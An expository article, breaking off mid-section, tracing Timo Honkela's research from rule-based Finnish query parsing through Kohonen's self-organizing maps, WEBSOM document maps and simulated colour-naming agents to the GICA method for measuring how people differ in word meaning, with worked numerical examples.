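# Timo Honkela's work on language and AI, from self-organizing maps to the Peace Machine

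## From hand-written language rules to Kohonen's neural networks, 1984–1995

Timo Honkela (4 August 1962 – May 2020) was a Finnish computer scientist who studied how computers can process human language and why people so often misunderstand each other. In the 1980s he worked on programs that followed hand-written grammar rules. Around 1990 he turned to neural networks, programs that adjust their internal numbers in response to examples. He later joined the Helsinki laboratory of Teuvo Kohonen, who had invented a neural network called the self-organizing map (SOM). Honkela and his colleagues used the SOM to arrange words and documents by similarity, and later measured how much individuals differ in what they mean by a word. In 2017 he published *Rauhankone* (The Peace Machine), which proposed using machine learning to reduce misunderstanding and conflict. The proposal grew out of a technical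 problem he had worked on for about thirty years, so his research can help readers judge which parts of it rest on working methods.

### Career

- 1984–87: University of Oulu, teaching assistant and lecturer (Lisp, logic programming, artificial intelligence)
- 1984–89, with breaks: researcher in the Kielikone language project at Sitra, a Finnish public fund
- 1989–90: systems engineer at VTKK, the state computer centre
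- 1990 to 1994 or 1995: researcher at VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland
- 1994 or 1995 to 1998: researcher in Kohonen's laboratory at Helsinki University of Technology, with a doctorate on the SOM in language processing
- 1998–2000: professor at the University of Art and Design Helsinki
- 2000–02: chief executive and director of research at the company Gurusoft
- 2003–05: acting professor at Helsinki University of Technology
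- 2006–13: chief research scientist at the same university, which became part of Aalto University in 2010
- From 2014: professor of research into digital materials at the University of Helsinki and the National Library of Finland

Most of the dates up to 2000 come from a curriculum vitae that Honkela kept on the website of the University of Art and Design Helsinki and last updated in January 2000. The later ones come from *Timo Honkela*, a profile he wrote for the University of Helsinki. The curriculum vitae dates his move to Kohonen's laboratory to 1995, while the profile dates it to 1994. His first paper with Kohonen appeared in 1995, which fits either date. In the profile, he stayed until 1999, a year later than in the curriculum vitae. The university's page gives the date of his death as 5 May 2020, but other accounts give 9 May.

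### A database that took questions in Finnish

Sitra launched Kielikone in 1982 to develop computational models of written Finnish. The name means "language machine" and shares the word *kone* with *Rauhankone*, the Peace Machine. *AWARE* (Lehtola and Honkela, 1987) describes the target application as a portable program that would accept questions in ordinary Finnish and fetch the answers from a database. *Lessons learned in computational modeling of language learning and conceptual change* (Honkela, 2013) gives the example of a question about the turnover of the ten largest listed forestry companies. The program analysed the form of each word, worked out which words depended on which, turned the resulting tree into a logical structure, and built a database query from that.

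According to Honkela's *Hierarchical multilevel processing model for natural language database interface* (1988), Finnish required this layering. Finnish is an agglutinating language, which means it uses word endings to express much of what English expresses with separate words. The dictionary form of "company" is *yritys*, but in the project's sample questions it appears as *yritykset* (companies), *yritysten* (of the companies) and *yrityksillä* (in "which companies have…"). A plain search for the letters *yritys* would find only one of those three. Verbs are even harder to handle, since a single verb can have more than 10,000 forms. A program therefore has to break words into their parts before it can process them further.

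The program then has to choose between meanings. The verb *kuulua* can mean to belong, to be part of something, or to be audible, and each use needed its own rule. Lehtola and Honkela's rule for the first meaning applied if the verb was in the third person, its subject was a concrete noun in one of two grammatical cases, and it came with a noun for a legal person, such as a company, in the case that roughly corresponds to "to". The program then replaced that part of the tree with a structure labelled "possession".

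Further rules mapped different wordings to the same logical form. Honkela, Lehtola and Valkonen (1987), in *Predication Graphs as Canonical Representation of Query Sentences*, gave the example of "countries that produce vessels" and "countries producing vessels", which should both become produce(X,Y) and country(X) and vessel(Y). The rules also had to search the earlier conversation, because the same words can mean different things depending on what came before. "Turnover of Nokia?" is a complete request if it comes first, but if it follows a question about whether another company has more employees than the forestry average, it is probably a shortened version of that question, now about Nokia's turnover.

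By 1987 the part of the system that handled meaning had almost 400 rules, and a prototype for a Finnish business database was in daily use. The prototype was slow, taking between 5 and 50 seconds of processor time to handle a one-line question on a VAX-11/780, a common minicomputer of the period. The meaning rules and query building accounted for about half of that time. Lehtola and Honkela wrote that "at the first glance the figures may depress," but they expected to improve them.

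### What the rules could not hold

Honkela drew two conclusions from building the interface. The first was that a large language system needs a vast amount of knowledge, which was a bigger problem than speed. Honkela and colleagues reported that the work grows faster than the number of topics, because a new topic often forces corrections to rules already written. Their example was again possession. A rule that converts "This car belongs to my father" into "My father owns this car" looks safe because the two sentences mean the same, but it also turns "My heart belongs to my daddy" into "My daddy owns my heart". They regarded such cases as typical of natural language, and said that people learn general rules from examples and note the exceptions as they go.

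In 1987 their answer was mostly better tools: a graphical rule editor, a generator that suggested new rules, and a program that re-ran all the old test sentences after each significant change. They also planned to try machine learning, and Honkela gave a talk that June called "Disambiguation by Learning". The prototype gave them first-hand experience of how quickly exceptions accumulate, though a prototype for business questions cannot prove that hand-written rules fail at a larger scale. Ambiguity is common even among words with little inflection. Järvinen reported in 1994 that 16.4% of the words in a 500,000-word sample had more than one possible form or grammatical role.

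Honkela's second conclusion was that more rules would not be enough, because symbolic logic on its own is a poor way to represent what words mean. He explained this in a 1992 article, *Connectionism and Linguistics*, using the semantic network, a standard device in which labelled points stand for things or properties and labelled links stand for relations. A semantic network can easily represent "This is a red brick. It is also a toy". But it assumes a world of separate objects with definite properties, and a word like "big" has no fixed boundary. What counts as big depends on the context (a big city, a big lie) and on the speaker, since a child and an adult may draw the boundary in different places.

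Another example in the article is a boy who tells his mother that he will be home at two o'clock and arrives at about three. She may be angry or delighted. If he meant two in the afternoon and she understood two at night, a symbolic system can handle the confusion by listing two meanings. Honkela thought the problem was harder, and possibly more common, when both have the same hour in mind but "at two o'clock" covers two hours for one of them and ten minutes for the other. Logic in which every statement is either true or false has no natural way to represent that difference. In a footnote, written twenty-five years before *Rauhankone*, he remarked that such differences matter in many areas of life, "not to mention the questions of war and peace".

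Honkela accepted that rules can include numbers too. Each rule can have a probability of success, or use fuzzy sets, in which an item belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. One can also keep splitting categories to deal with exceptions, although he noted that a pessimist would expect practically every word to end up with its own category. The main difficulty is setting the numbers, such as deciding how big a thing must be to count as 0.7 big, for which speaker and in what setting. Honkela proposed having a neural network learn such values from examples.

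The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a serious objection to this in 1988. They argued that a theory of language must represent how larger expressions are built out of parts, and that neural networks did not do so properly. Honkela pointed to a network by Niklasson and Sharkey that could encode nested expressions and perform operations on the encodings. This is evidence that networks can represent such structure, but it is a long way from showing that a network could do all the work of the Finnish parser. Honkela also acknowledged the practical limits of 1992, including the amount of experience a network would need and the small size of the networks then available, and he called his own account of the field rather optimistic.

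The two periods overlapped. All seven entries for 1988 in the Laboratory of Computer and Information Science's *Publications by Timo Honkela* concern rule-based language processing. The next entries, from 1991, include a first experiment with the SOM, done with Ari Vepsäläinen. That year Honkela and Lehtola also published an expert system for public-transport timetables, and in 1992 Honkela and Riitta Alkula reported on using Finnish word-analysis programs for text search. Honkela had thus been working with Kohonen's method for about three or four years before he moved to Kohonen's laboratory.

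### How a self-organizing map learns

Kohonen (1934–2021) spent most of his career at Helsinki University of Technology, where the Neural Networks Research Centre developed around his inventions. He developed the self-organizing map (SOM) in the early 1980s and first applied it to turning speech into text. Honkela had a particular reason to prefer it to backpropagation, then the most widely used neural network method, which needs a correct answer for every training example so that the network can reduce its error. For the meaning of "big" there may be no correct answer, because people legitimately differ. A SOM uses only the data, without correct answers, and arranges it on a grid so that similar items lie near each other.

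The grid usually has two dimensions, like a sheet of squared paper. Each node on it stores a model vector, a list of numbers exactly as long as the list that describes one data item. At the start these numbers can be random. Honkela, in *Description of Kohonen's Self-Organizing Map*, set out the procedure, which runs as follows for each input x:

1. Compare x with all the model vectors and find the node c whose vector is closest to it. Researchers call this node the winner.
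2. Move the model vectors of c and of its neighbours on the grid part of the way towards x, and leave all the other nodes alone.
3. Take the next input. As training goes on, gradually reduce both the size of the move and the size of the neighbourhood.

The formula for the move in step 2 is

m(t+1) = m(t) + a(t)[x(t) − m(t)]

Here m(t) is a node's model vector at step t, and the bracketed term is the difference between the input and that vector. The step size a(t) lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the vector doesn't change, at 0.5 it moves halfway to the input, and at 1 it becomes equal to the input. The winning node is the one whose model vector is closest to the input. The nodes near it on the grid move with it, whether or not their own vectors are close to the input.

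For example, suppose three nodes in a row store the numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The input is 0.6, a is 0.5, and the neighbourhood includes the nodes on either side of the winner. The nodes are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 away from the input, so the middle one wins. The left node then moves to 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.4, and the same formula moves the middle node to 0.55 and the right node to 0.75.

| Node | Before | Winner and neighbours move | Only the winner moves |
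|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Right | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

When all three nodes move, they all get closer to 0.6, and the gaps between them shrink by half. If the neighbourhood stayed this wide, the nodes would have trouble specialising. When only the winning middle node moves, it fits the input just as well, and the other two keep their values.

Moving the neighbours along with the winner helps put the row in order. For example, a row might start out of order at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, with an input of 0.1 and a still at 0.5. The third node wins and moves to 0.15. Its one neighbour, the middle node, moves from 0.9 to 0.5, and the first node is too far away on the grid to change. The row now reads 0.6, 0.5, 0.15, which is in order from high to low. If only the winner had moved, the row would read 0.6, 0.9, 0.15, which is still out of order. Without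 the neighbours, a node's place in the row would not affect what it learned, and the result would be a set of unrelated prototypes rather than a map. This is why training begins with a wide neighbourhood, which sorts out the overall order, and ends with a narrow one, which lets each node settle on its own kind of input.

Honkela demonstrated the same process with colours on a grid of 7 by 11 nodes. Each colour was a list of three numbers for its red, green and blue content. Antique white, for example, was 250, 235, 215, and brown was 165, 42, 42. The step size started at 0.2 and the neighbourhood width at 5, and both fell steadily during training. The nodes began with random colours and ended with similar colours side by side. Honkela added names only after training, by finding the winning node for each named colour and writing the name there.

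A common check on a finished map is its average quantization error, the average distance between each input and its winner. It measures fit but gives little information about order. In the jumbled row above, the input ends up 0.05 from its winner whether or not the neighbour moves. Cottrell and Fort proved in 1987 that the learning process converges in the one-dimensional case, but general results about ordering were much harder to obtain. Honkela left that mathematics to others because he was interested in using the map as a model of how people interpret language.

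## Maps of words and documents, 1995–2002

A SOM works on lists of numbers, so Honkela first had to turn words into numbers. Spelling doesn't help, because words with similar spellings can have unrelated meanings. In his example, "window" and "widow" differ by one letter, but "window" is related in meaning to "glass". In 1989 Helge Ritter and Kohonen had instead described each word by the words that occur next to it. A SOM trained on such descriptions is a word category map.

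### Building a word category map

The program first gives every word a code of random numbers, usually 90 of them in Honkela's experiments. The codes don't represent meaning and only need to differ from each other. Each code could instead have one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in its own word's position and 0 everywhere else, but a vocabulary of 7,000 words would then need 7,000 numbers per word. Random codes of 90 numbers are much shorter and almost as distinct.

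The program then goes through the text. For each word it averages the codes of all the words that come directly before it, and separately the codes of all the words that come directly after it. Kohonen (2010), in *Contextually Self-Organized Maps of Chinese Words*, wrote the resulting description of a word w as

x(w) = average of [r(i−1), ε r(i), r(i+1)] over all positions i where w occurs

Here r(i) is the code of the word at position i, and ε is a small number that limits the influence of the word's own code. Each code has 90 numbers, so each description has 270. These descriptions are the input to the SOM.

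An example text has four sentences: "The king slept. The queen slept. The king ate. The queen ate." If the full stop counts as a word, and another one comes before the first sentence, the neighbours are as follows.

| Word | Average of the words before | Average of the words after |
|---|---|---|
| the | full stop | half "king", half "queen" |
| king | "the" | half "slept", half "ate" |
| queen | "the" | half "slept", half "ate" |
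| slept | half "king", half "queen" | full stop |
| ate | half "king", half "queen" | full stop |

The rows for "king" and "queen" are identical, so their descriptions differ only in the part that ε keeps small. Suppose every code has length 1, the codes are uncorrelated, and ε is 0.2. Then "king" and "queen" are about 0.28 apart, as are "slept" and "ate", while any other two words in the table are about 1.75 apart. A SOM trained on this text would put "king" and "queen" on the same node or close together, although nothing in its input labels them as nouns or as royal.

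The method groups words that can appear in the same contexts, and these don't always have similar meanings. Kohonen's own example was that opposites such as "big" and "small" may end up together, just as synonyms such as "big" and "large" do. Numerals cluster for the same reason.

### The Grimm tales

Ritter and Kohonen had used short sentences generated by a program. In 1995 Honkela, Ville Pulkki and Kohonen tried the method on real text, an English translation of the Grimm fairy tales. Honkela ran the first experiments and Pulkki continued them. They mapped the 150 most common words. *A Note on Local Ultrametricity in Text*, an unrelated study, counted 7,443 distinct words among the 280,629 in 209 of the tales. If the 1995 collection was of similar size, the map covered about 2% of the vocabulary.

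Honkela described the resulting map in *Learning to Understand* (1997). Verbs formed an area at the top, and nouns gathered in the opposite corner. Modal verbs (words such as "can" and "must") had their own area. Among the nouns, words for living things were separated from words for lifeless ones. The input contained no grammatical labels, so the groups reflected only which words appeared next to each other. In February 1997, Honkela told linguists on the Funknet mailing list about the map in a message titled *real neurologists, Kohonen maps*, and wrote that it was interesting to compare the map with some findings about the brain.

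The study showed that neighbouring words carry enough information to recover some grammar and a little meaning. It was an easy case, because common words occur often enough to give stable averages, and the researchers judged the groups by eye. Honkela knew that maps were hard to judge, since the average quantization error does not show whether the words are in sensible places. In *Comparisons of Self-Organized Word Category Maps* (1997), he used a method by Samuel Kaski and Krista Lagus, two colleagues in Kohonen's laboratory, to compare maps with different numbers of words and different kinds of neighbourhood. He also tried lists of words that should end up close together. He thought it practically impossible to satisfy every viewer, partly because the text may lack the necessary information and partly because viewers expect different things.

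### WEBSOM: from words to documents

The word maps were used mainly to find documents. A keyword search works only if the searcher picks the words the writer used, and people are bad at this. Honkela cited a 1987 experiment by Furnas and colleagues in which two people spontaneously chose the same word for an object less than 20% of the time. Even trained indexers gave the same document different index terms. A search also does not show what it has missed, which is a particular problem for someone who does not know the subject.

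WEBSOM, which Honkela, Kaski, Lagus and Kohonen developed from 1996, arranged a whole document collection on a map that people could explore. A standard way to compare documents was to count how often each word occurs in them, but this treats all words as equally different. By that measure, a text about a king is no closer to one about a queen than to one about a carburettor. WEBSOM addressed this by using two maps, one for words and one for documents.

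The program begins with a word category map of the collection's vocabulary. It then goes through each document word by word and counts how many words fall on each node of that map, treating words on the same node as the same. These counts form a histogram, which Honkela compared to a fingerprint of the document.

The next step, smoothing, extends this to words on neighbouring nodes. Suppose "king" and "queen" are on the second and third of seven nodes in a row, and one document contains "king" four times while another contains "queen" four times. Their histograms are 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, which do not overlap. Smoothing leaves half of each count on its own node and moves a quarter to the node on either side, so the histograms become 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0. On a common scale where 0 means nothing shared and 1 means identical proportions, their similarity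 rises from 0 to 0.67. A document about something on the sixth node would still have a similarity of 0 to the "king" document. Smoothing makes sense only because the word map has an order, since word groups in an unordered list have no neighbours.

The smoothed histograms then went into a second SOM, which placed similar documents near each other. Users viewed this document map as a set of web pages, where they could click on an area to zoom in and then open the documents. Light shading meant that neighbouring nodes had similar model vectors, and dark shading meant that the vectors differed sharply, so clusters appeared as light patches with dark borders.

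The first maps, in 1996, held about 5,000 documents. The team worked mainly with messages from newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the early internet. In the first version, the input also included the group each document belonged to, which helped keep the groups apart. The next version used only the text, which was a harder and more useful test because most collections are not already sorted. Lagus made a map of conference abstracts in 1997, and by the end of that year the team had methods for maps of up to a million documents.

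One could check such a map by seeing whether it placed documents from the same known category together. The usual test of a search system, which is stricter, takes a fixed set of questions, each with a list of the documents that answer it, and measures how many of those documents the system finds. The WEBSOM team did not run that test on these maps, so their results are better evidence of how well the maps sorted documents by topic than of whether the maps helped people find things.

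Honkela was careful to say who had done what. He came up with the two-level design, made the first contributions on word maps and provided most of the linguistic interpretations. Kaski was the main originator of the smoothing and of the fast table look-ups for encoding documents. Kohonen suggested the shortcuts that made very large maps possible. Honkela named Lagus as one of the four people who jointly developed many of the ideas, implementations and experiments, but did not try to separate their individual contributions to that work. Lagus was the first author of several WEBSOM papers, including the 1999 overview *WEBSOM for textual data mining*.

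### The thesis of 1997

Honkela defended his thesis, *Self-Organizing Maps in Natural Language Processing*, on 12 December 1997. Dieter Merkl, who had used SOMs to group descriptions of software components, questioned him, and about 70 people came, according to Honkela's *Pictures of the defense and karonkka party* (1998). A *karonkka* is the dinner after a Finnish thesis defence.

The thesis joined an introduction to nine earlier publications. Its argument starts from the trouble with Kielikone. Honkela pointed to CYC, an American project that had spent dozens of person-years writing down everyday knowledge as rules and symbols. Honkela thought that adding more rules and symbols would not solve the problem, partly because the world keeps changing. Fuzzy logic was an improvement, but somebody still has to choose the features. Whether John is tall depends on age and sex as well as height,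 and a fuzzy system takes age and sex into account only if its designer included them. Honkela wanted the categories to come from the data.

He called the groups on a word map "emerging categories" and its nodes "adaptive prototypes". The second term refers to prototype theory in psychology, associated with Eleanor Rosch, which holds that something belongs to a category because it resembles a typical example. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The psychologist Brian MacWhinney had complained that the theory says too little about how concepts relate to each other and how they develop. A SOM could help with both, since each node changes with the input and its neighbours change with it. That makes it a possible model of how categories form, but the thesis did not test it against data on how children or adults learn them.

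In an experiment with colours, Honkela trained one map mainly on their red, green and blue content. "White" and "ghost white" shared a node with the very light "alice blue", and reds, oranges and browns overlapped. The colour names were sorted into nine classes, such as green and blue. When Honkela then gave the names ten times as much weight, the map followed the classes much more closely. In *Learning to Understand*, he concluded from this kind of result that constantly hearing labels for what they see can change how people group it. He expected abstract concepts to differ more between people than colours do, because less physical input constrains them. The colour maps illustrate how labels could affect grouping, but they are not evidence that this happens in people.

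Honkela acknowledged that the method lost the differences between a word's uses by averaging all its contexts. The Finnish verb *kuulua*, which can mean to belong or to be audible, would get a single description between the two. In 1995, Pulkki had proposed giving each word its own small map, on which different nodes could stand for different senses, but the standard method continued to use the average.

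The word maps also left unsolved the problem Honkela had started with, Finnish inflection. They treated every form of a word as a separate word. This worked well enough in English, but a Finnish verb has so many forms that most of them would have hardly any contexts to average. Reducing all the forms to one is also imperfect because, as Kohonen later noted, it loses the meaning carried by the endings. In 2009 and 2010 he avoided the problem by mapping Chinese, which does not inflect words, using a corpus of about 1.5 million words that Honkela helped to convert. Words' positions on that map seemed to reflect their roles in the sentence as well as their word classes.

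Honkela also wrote that it would be useful to study whether users were satisfied with WEBSOM, which he had not done in the thesis. This was an important gap, because he had argued that overall satisfaction matters more than any single measure of relevance.

In the preface to his thesis, dated 2 December 1997, Honkela hoped that the work would give some insight into how people learn to understand, and why understanding is hard even when they use the same words. He wrote that the methods might help people find relevant information and, in the long run, contribute to "preventing unnecessary misunderstandings". The thesis included a working system for finding information, but its work on misunderstandings was mainly a model of communicating agents, which Honkela had begun in 1993.

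### Seven million patents without a word map

The largest WEBSOM map left out the part Timo Honkela had contributed. In *Self organization of a massive document collection* (2000), Kohonen, Kaski and colleagues arranged 6,840,568 patent abstracts on a map of 1,002,240 nodes. The paper lists a "J. Honkela", who is easy to confuse with Timo, but the full list of authors gives the name as Jukka Honkela. Timo thanked a Jukka Honkela in his thesis and later wrote a paper with him.

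Training a map of that size from scratch would have taken far too long, so the team first trained a map of 435 nodes and enlarged it three times, by factors of 16, 16 and 9, estimating the new model vectors from the old ones each time. After each enlargement they adjusted the map, searching for each document's best-matching node only near its previous one. In a smaller trial, similar shortcuts took about a tenth of the normal time and gave maps of similar quality. Even so, the last adjustment of the full map took several weeks, and the team could do it only once.

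They replaced the word map with random projection. After they removed rare and very common words, the vocabulary still had more than 43,000 words, so a plain word count would have needed that many numbers per document. The team used 500. The program assigns each word a few of the 500 positions at random and adds the word's weight at those positions whenever the word occurs. Words concentrated in a few fields of technology get more weight than words that occur everywhere. The individual positions have no meaning, but documents that share many words end up with similar lists of numbers, and on average the method preserves the similarities between the original word counts.

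Kohonen and colleagues said they made the change because the sorting of words into categories had been "more or less haphazard" and documents ended up with others of their own class more often without it. Random projection also came close to latent semantic indexing, an established way of compressing word counts, while using a small fraction of the computation.

This result counts fairly strongly against the two-level design. Random projection sorted the documents better even though it treats "king" and "queen" as no more related than any other two words, which is the weakness the word map was meant to fix. A likely explanation is that two abstracts on the same subject usually share enough words anyway, so merging similar words adds little and sometimes merges the wrong ones. But the test only concerned patent classes, so it does not show that word maps are a poor way to study how words are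 used, and Honkela went on using them for that. He also returned to the two-level WEBSOM in 2013, in a paper with Michael Knapek in the Laboratory of Computer and Information Science's list of his publications.

### What has lasted

Today's language models also represent words as lists of numbers learned from the surrounding text, and words with similar uses get similar lists. Researchers outside Helsinki worked on this idea too, including Hinrich Schütze, who built word spaces from co-occurrence in 1992 without a SOM. Current models largely avoid the averaging problem because they compute a new list each time a word occurs, so *kuulua* can have a different list in each sentence.

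WEBSOM's general plan has also lasted. According to *ClusterFusion* (2025), the typical way to group texts is still to turn them into lists of numbers and then cluster the lists. Making the result readable is still difficult. In WEBSOM, one could at least look up which words belonged to each number in a document's fingerprint, but the 500 numbers for a patent had no such meaning. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) addresses this difficulty by making the numbers represent answers to questions about the text. *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora* (2025) arranges documents in a tree and uses a language model to describe the branches.

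The SOM now has only a small place in language processing. Kohonen wrote in 2010 that word maps had few practical applications, though he considered them important for cognitive linguistics, the study of language as part of human thought. The method is still used in other fields, and much of its appeal is that people can look at the result. In *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps*, Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion (2025) mention recent work on debt crises, epidemiology, image processing and planning drone patrols, along with one language task, classifying the sentiment of texts.

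### The Media Lab and Gurusoft

That appeal mattered in Honkela's next post, as a professor in the Media Lab at the University of Art and Design Helsinki. On the Media Lab's website, Honkela (1999) presented the SOM as a model of biological neural networks and a new paradigm for AI, but also as a tool for visualisation and building applications. One of his papers from 2000 was on SOMs and constructive learning, the view that students build their own knowledge rather than receive it ready-made.

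The best-known product of this period was *Pockets Full of Memories*, an installation by the artist George Legrady that opened at the Centre Pompidou in Paris in 2001. Visitors scanned an object they had with them and described it by answering questions on a screen. A SOM arranged the objects by the similarity of their descriptions. The resulting map was projected on a wall and changed as more visitors took part. Two keyrings of the same kind could appear far apart if their owners described them differently. Legrady and Honkela described the installation in the journal *Visual Communication* in 2002.

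By then Honkela had left the university to run Gurusoft. He kept working on document maps after leaving the company. In 2003 he, Jukka Honkela and two others presented a map interface for document collections. In 2004 he published a paper with Raimo Nordfors and Raimo Tuuli on using document maps for competence management, which means keeping track of what people in an organisation know.

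## Measuring how people differ in what they mean, 1991–2013

Honkela's first experiment with the SOM, done with Ari Vepsäläinen in 1991, dealt with imprecise words for size. Honkela designed the study and ran the SOM experiments, while Vepsäläinen contributed knowledge of associative memories, which recover a whole stored pattern from part of it. The map combined a word with numbers describing its context, so a word like "big" could cover different ranges in different situations. In a 1993 paper, "Neural nets that discuss", Honkela added the speaker's identity, which let a map represent differences between people as well as between situations.

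### Adding the speaker to the map

Honkela wanted a system to learn explicitly where each speaker draws the boundaries of words such as "big", so each input to the map had three parts:

x = [code of the word, values describing the context, code of the speaker]

In the example of the boy who promised to be home "at two o'clock", suppose his mother's map stores when each of them actually arrived after using those words. The boy arrived 15, 60 and 105 minutes after two, and she arrived 0, 5 and 10 minutes after. Without the speaker's code, the map would hold all six times with no way to choose between them. With the code, a program can find the nodes that best match "at two o'clock" and the boy, look up the times stored there, and predict that he would arrive between 2:15 and 3:45. It could also start from a time and a listener and find the words which that listener would use.

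Honkela also compared two colour maps, one with many names for shades of blue and the other with only a few. A speaker who knew both maps could use the precise names with listeners who shared them, and more general names with everyone else. If the colour was in view, a listener with the simpler map could learn the new name. The purpose was to increase intersubjectivity, the degree to which different people attach the same meaning to the same expression. Honkela thought some error would always remain, because people have limited time to talk and often have nothing to point at.

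The model needs examples from each speaker, along with the actual value of what the word describes. That value can be read from a clock for "two o'clock", but no instrument can measure it for "fair" or "healthy". New speakers are also a problem because the map has no examples of their usage. The 1993 model could therefore represent known differences between people, but Honkela still needed a way to measure those differences for abstract words.

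### Simulated agents that develop a shared vocabulary

Between 2003 and 2008, Honkela and several colleagues studied communication between simulated agents, small programs each with its own concepts. In *Simulating Meaning Negotiation Using Observational Language Games* (2006), Lindh-Knuutila, Honkela and Lagus tested whether such agents could develop common names for colours, starting with no words.

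Each agent had a SOM of 16 by 12 nodes, which it trained on the 10,000 pixels of its own picture. All the pictures used the same eight basic colours with random variation added. After this training the maps stayed fixed, and the agents played 5,000 naming games:

1. The program picked a speaker and a hearer at random and showed both of them the same colour.
2. Each agent found the node on its own map that was closest to that colour.
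3. The speaker looked for words attached to that node or to nodes within a set distance, the search radius. It used the word with the best record of success, or invented one if it found none.
4. If the hearer found the same word in the corresponding area of its own map, the game succeeded, and both agents raised the word's score by one, up to a maximum of 20.
5. If the hearer did not find it, the speaker lowered the word's score by one and the hearer attached the word to its own node.

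The team tried populations of 2 to 10 agents and averaged ten runs of each simulation. With ten agents, it took about 1,250 games before 90% of recent games were successful. For a typical colour, 86% of the agents eventually preferred the same word. Smaller groups agreed faster, and at least 90% of their members preferred the same word. The agents ended up using between 10 and 17 words on average for the eight colours, so some synonyms remained.

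However, an agent could succeed without distinguishing the colours at all. The team checked for this with a measure called specificity, which for n colours is

specificity = (n² − sum of f) / (n² − n)

For each colour, f is the number of colours that share its preferred name. With eight colours, specificity is 1 if every colour has its own name and 0 if they all share one. If one word covers seven colours and another covers the eighth, specificity is (64 − 50) / 56 = 0.25. In simulations with six agents, specificity rose above 0.95 when the search radius was small. With the largest radius, it fell to about 0.3, although the games still succeeded. In one example, the word "bihi" labelled almost the entire map.

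This happened because both agents could already see the colour, so the hearer never needed the word to identify it. Lindh-Knuutila and colleagues proposed a harder game in which the hearer would have to pick the right object from several. Two people can likewise use the same word without trouble and learn little about what the other means by it.

The simulation also made agreement easier than it often is for people. The agents saw different pictures, but those pictures contained the same eight colours, so their maps had similar categories before the first game and they mainly had to agree on labels. People in a dispute over fairness may also have different categories, and a shared label could hide that difference. Honkela, Könönen and colleagues later proposed a framework for agents whose models of their situation differ, in *Simulating Processes of Concept Formation and Communication* (2008).

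### Word features that people can interpret

In 2010, Honkela, Aapo Hyvärinen and Jaakko Väyrynen presented WordICA, which describes each word by a set of separate features. Like a word category map, it starts from the contexts in which words occur. A common way to get such features is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the uncorrelated directions that account for most of the variation in a table. Once these features are put on the same scale, they stay uncorrelated however they are rotated, so the absence of correlation cannot identify one best set. Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the rotation that makes the features as statistically independent as possible. On word data, this tends to give each word high values on only a few features. The WordICA features corresponded to linguistic categories more clearly than the SVD features, which were hard for people to interpret.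 Readable features are useful for comparing how people use words because they can show what differs as well as how much. But WordICA analysed a whole collection of texts together and did not separate how individual writers used words.

### Grounded Intersubjective Concept Analysis

In December 2010, Honkela and five colleagues presented Grounded Intersubjective Concept Analysis (GICA), which made individuals part of the analysis, in a technical report. It was meant to reveal two kinds of communication failure described on Aalto University's *GICA* page. In false agreement, people appear to agree because they use the same words, but they mean different things. In false disagreement, people hold the same view but appear to disagree because they use different words or meanings.

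The colleagues had varied research backgrounds. Krista Lagus had worked on WEBSOM and the agent simulations. Juha Raitio had led a 2004 study of whether maps trained on different encodings of the same colours arrange them similarly, a question close to whether two people have similar concepts. Mika Pantzar, a consumer researcher, had worked with Honkela and Lasse Lindqvist on simulating practice theory, which explains social life through shared routines. Nina Janasik, who published as Nina Honkela by 2012, was first author on a 2009 article about text mining in qualitative research, which often uses material such as interviews. Tiina Lindh-Knuutila, first author on the 2006 simulation paper, also contributed to the report.

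Researchers begin a GICA study by choosing the people to compare, the concepts and the contexts. In the survey version, each person rates how strongly each concept belongs to each context, for example from 1 to 5. In the text version, a program counts how often each person uses each concept in each context. Ordinary text analysis uses a two-way table, such as words by documents, and GICA adds the person as a third dimension. The result is a Subject-Object-Context tensor, in which the subjects are the people and the objects are the concepts. The entry X(s, o, c) records how strongly person s connects concept o with context c.

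Suppose Anna and Ben rate the words "fair" and "decent" in the contexts "equal shares" and "reward for effort". Two people, two words and two contexts make eight ratings. Most methods of analysis need an ordinary table, so the next step is to flatten the tensor by giving each combination of person and word its own row:

| Person and word | Equal shares | Reward for effort |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, "fair" | 5 | 1 |
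| Ben, "fair" | 1 | 5 |
| Anna, "decent" | 3 | 3 |
| Ben, "decent" | 5 | 1 |

For "fair", Anna's ratings are (5, 1) and Ben's are (1, 5). The distance between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, the largest possible with two ratings on this scale. If a company offers them a "fair deal", both may accept, but their agreement would be false because Anna expects equal shares and Ben expects more for whoever worked harder. Averaging their ratings gives (3, 3), which describes neither of them, so an analysis that combined everyone's usage would hide the difference.

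The table also contains a possible false disagreement. Anna rates "fair" exactly as Ben rates "decent". If Anna asks for a fair deal while Ben rejects "fair" and asks for a decent one, they may both want equal shares. GICA can detect this because it compares Anna's use of one word with Ben's use of another.

The final step is to display the rows to show which ones are similar. A larger study might have 20 people, 5 concepts and 10 contexts, or 1,000 ratings. Flattening them by person and concept gives 100 rows of 10 numbers, which show how each person uses each concept. Flattening them by person alone gives 20 rows of 50 numbers, which are better for finding groups of people. A SOM can arrange either set of rows on a grid. Multidimensional scaling places them as points on a plane, preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. The Neighbor Retrieval Visualizer (NeRV) is designed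 to keep similar rows close together without making unrelated rows look like neighbours.

Flattening loses some information. In the example table, an ordinary SOM would get no information about which rows belong to Anna and which to Ben. One alternative is a trilinear model, which assigns every person, concept and context its own set of numbers and multiplies them to estimate each cell. The Laboratory of Computer and Information Science lists a 2012 paper in which Raitio, Tapani Raiko and Honkela combined such models with two-way ones to analyse three-way tables of counts.

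### The two case studies of 2012

In 2012 Honkela, Raitio, Lagus, Ilari Nieminen, Nina Honkela and Pantzar demonstrated both ways of collecting the data. Their first case study used a survey of concepts related to health and wellbeing. The subject suits GICA because one person may connect wellbeing mainly with exercise and another with rest or friends. A single score for how much people value wellbeing would not show that difference.

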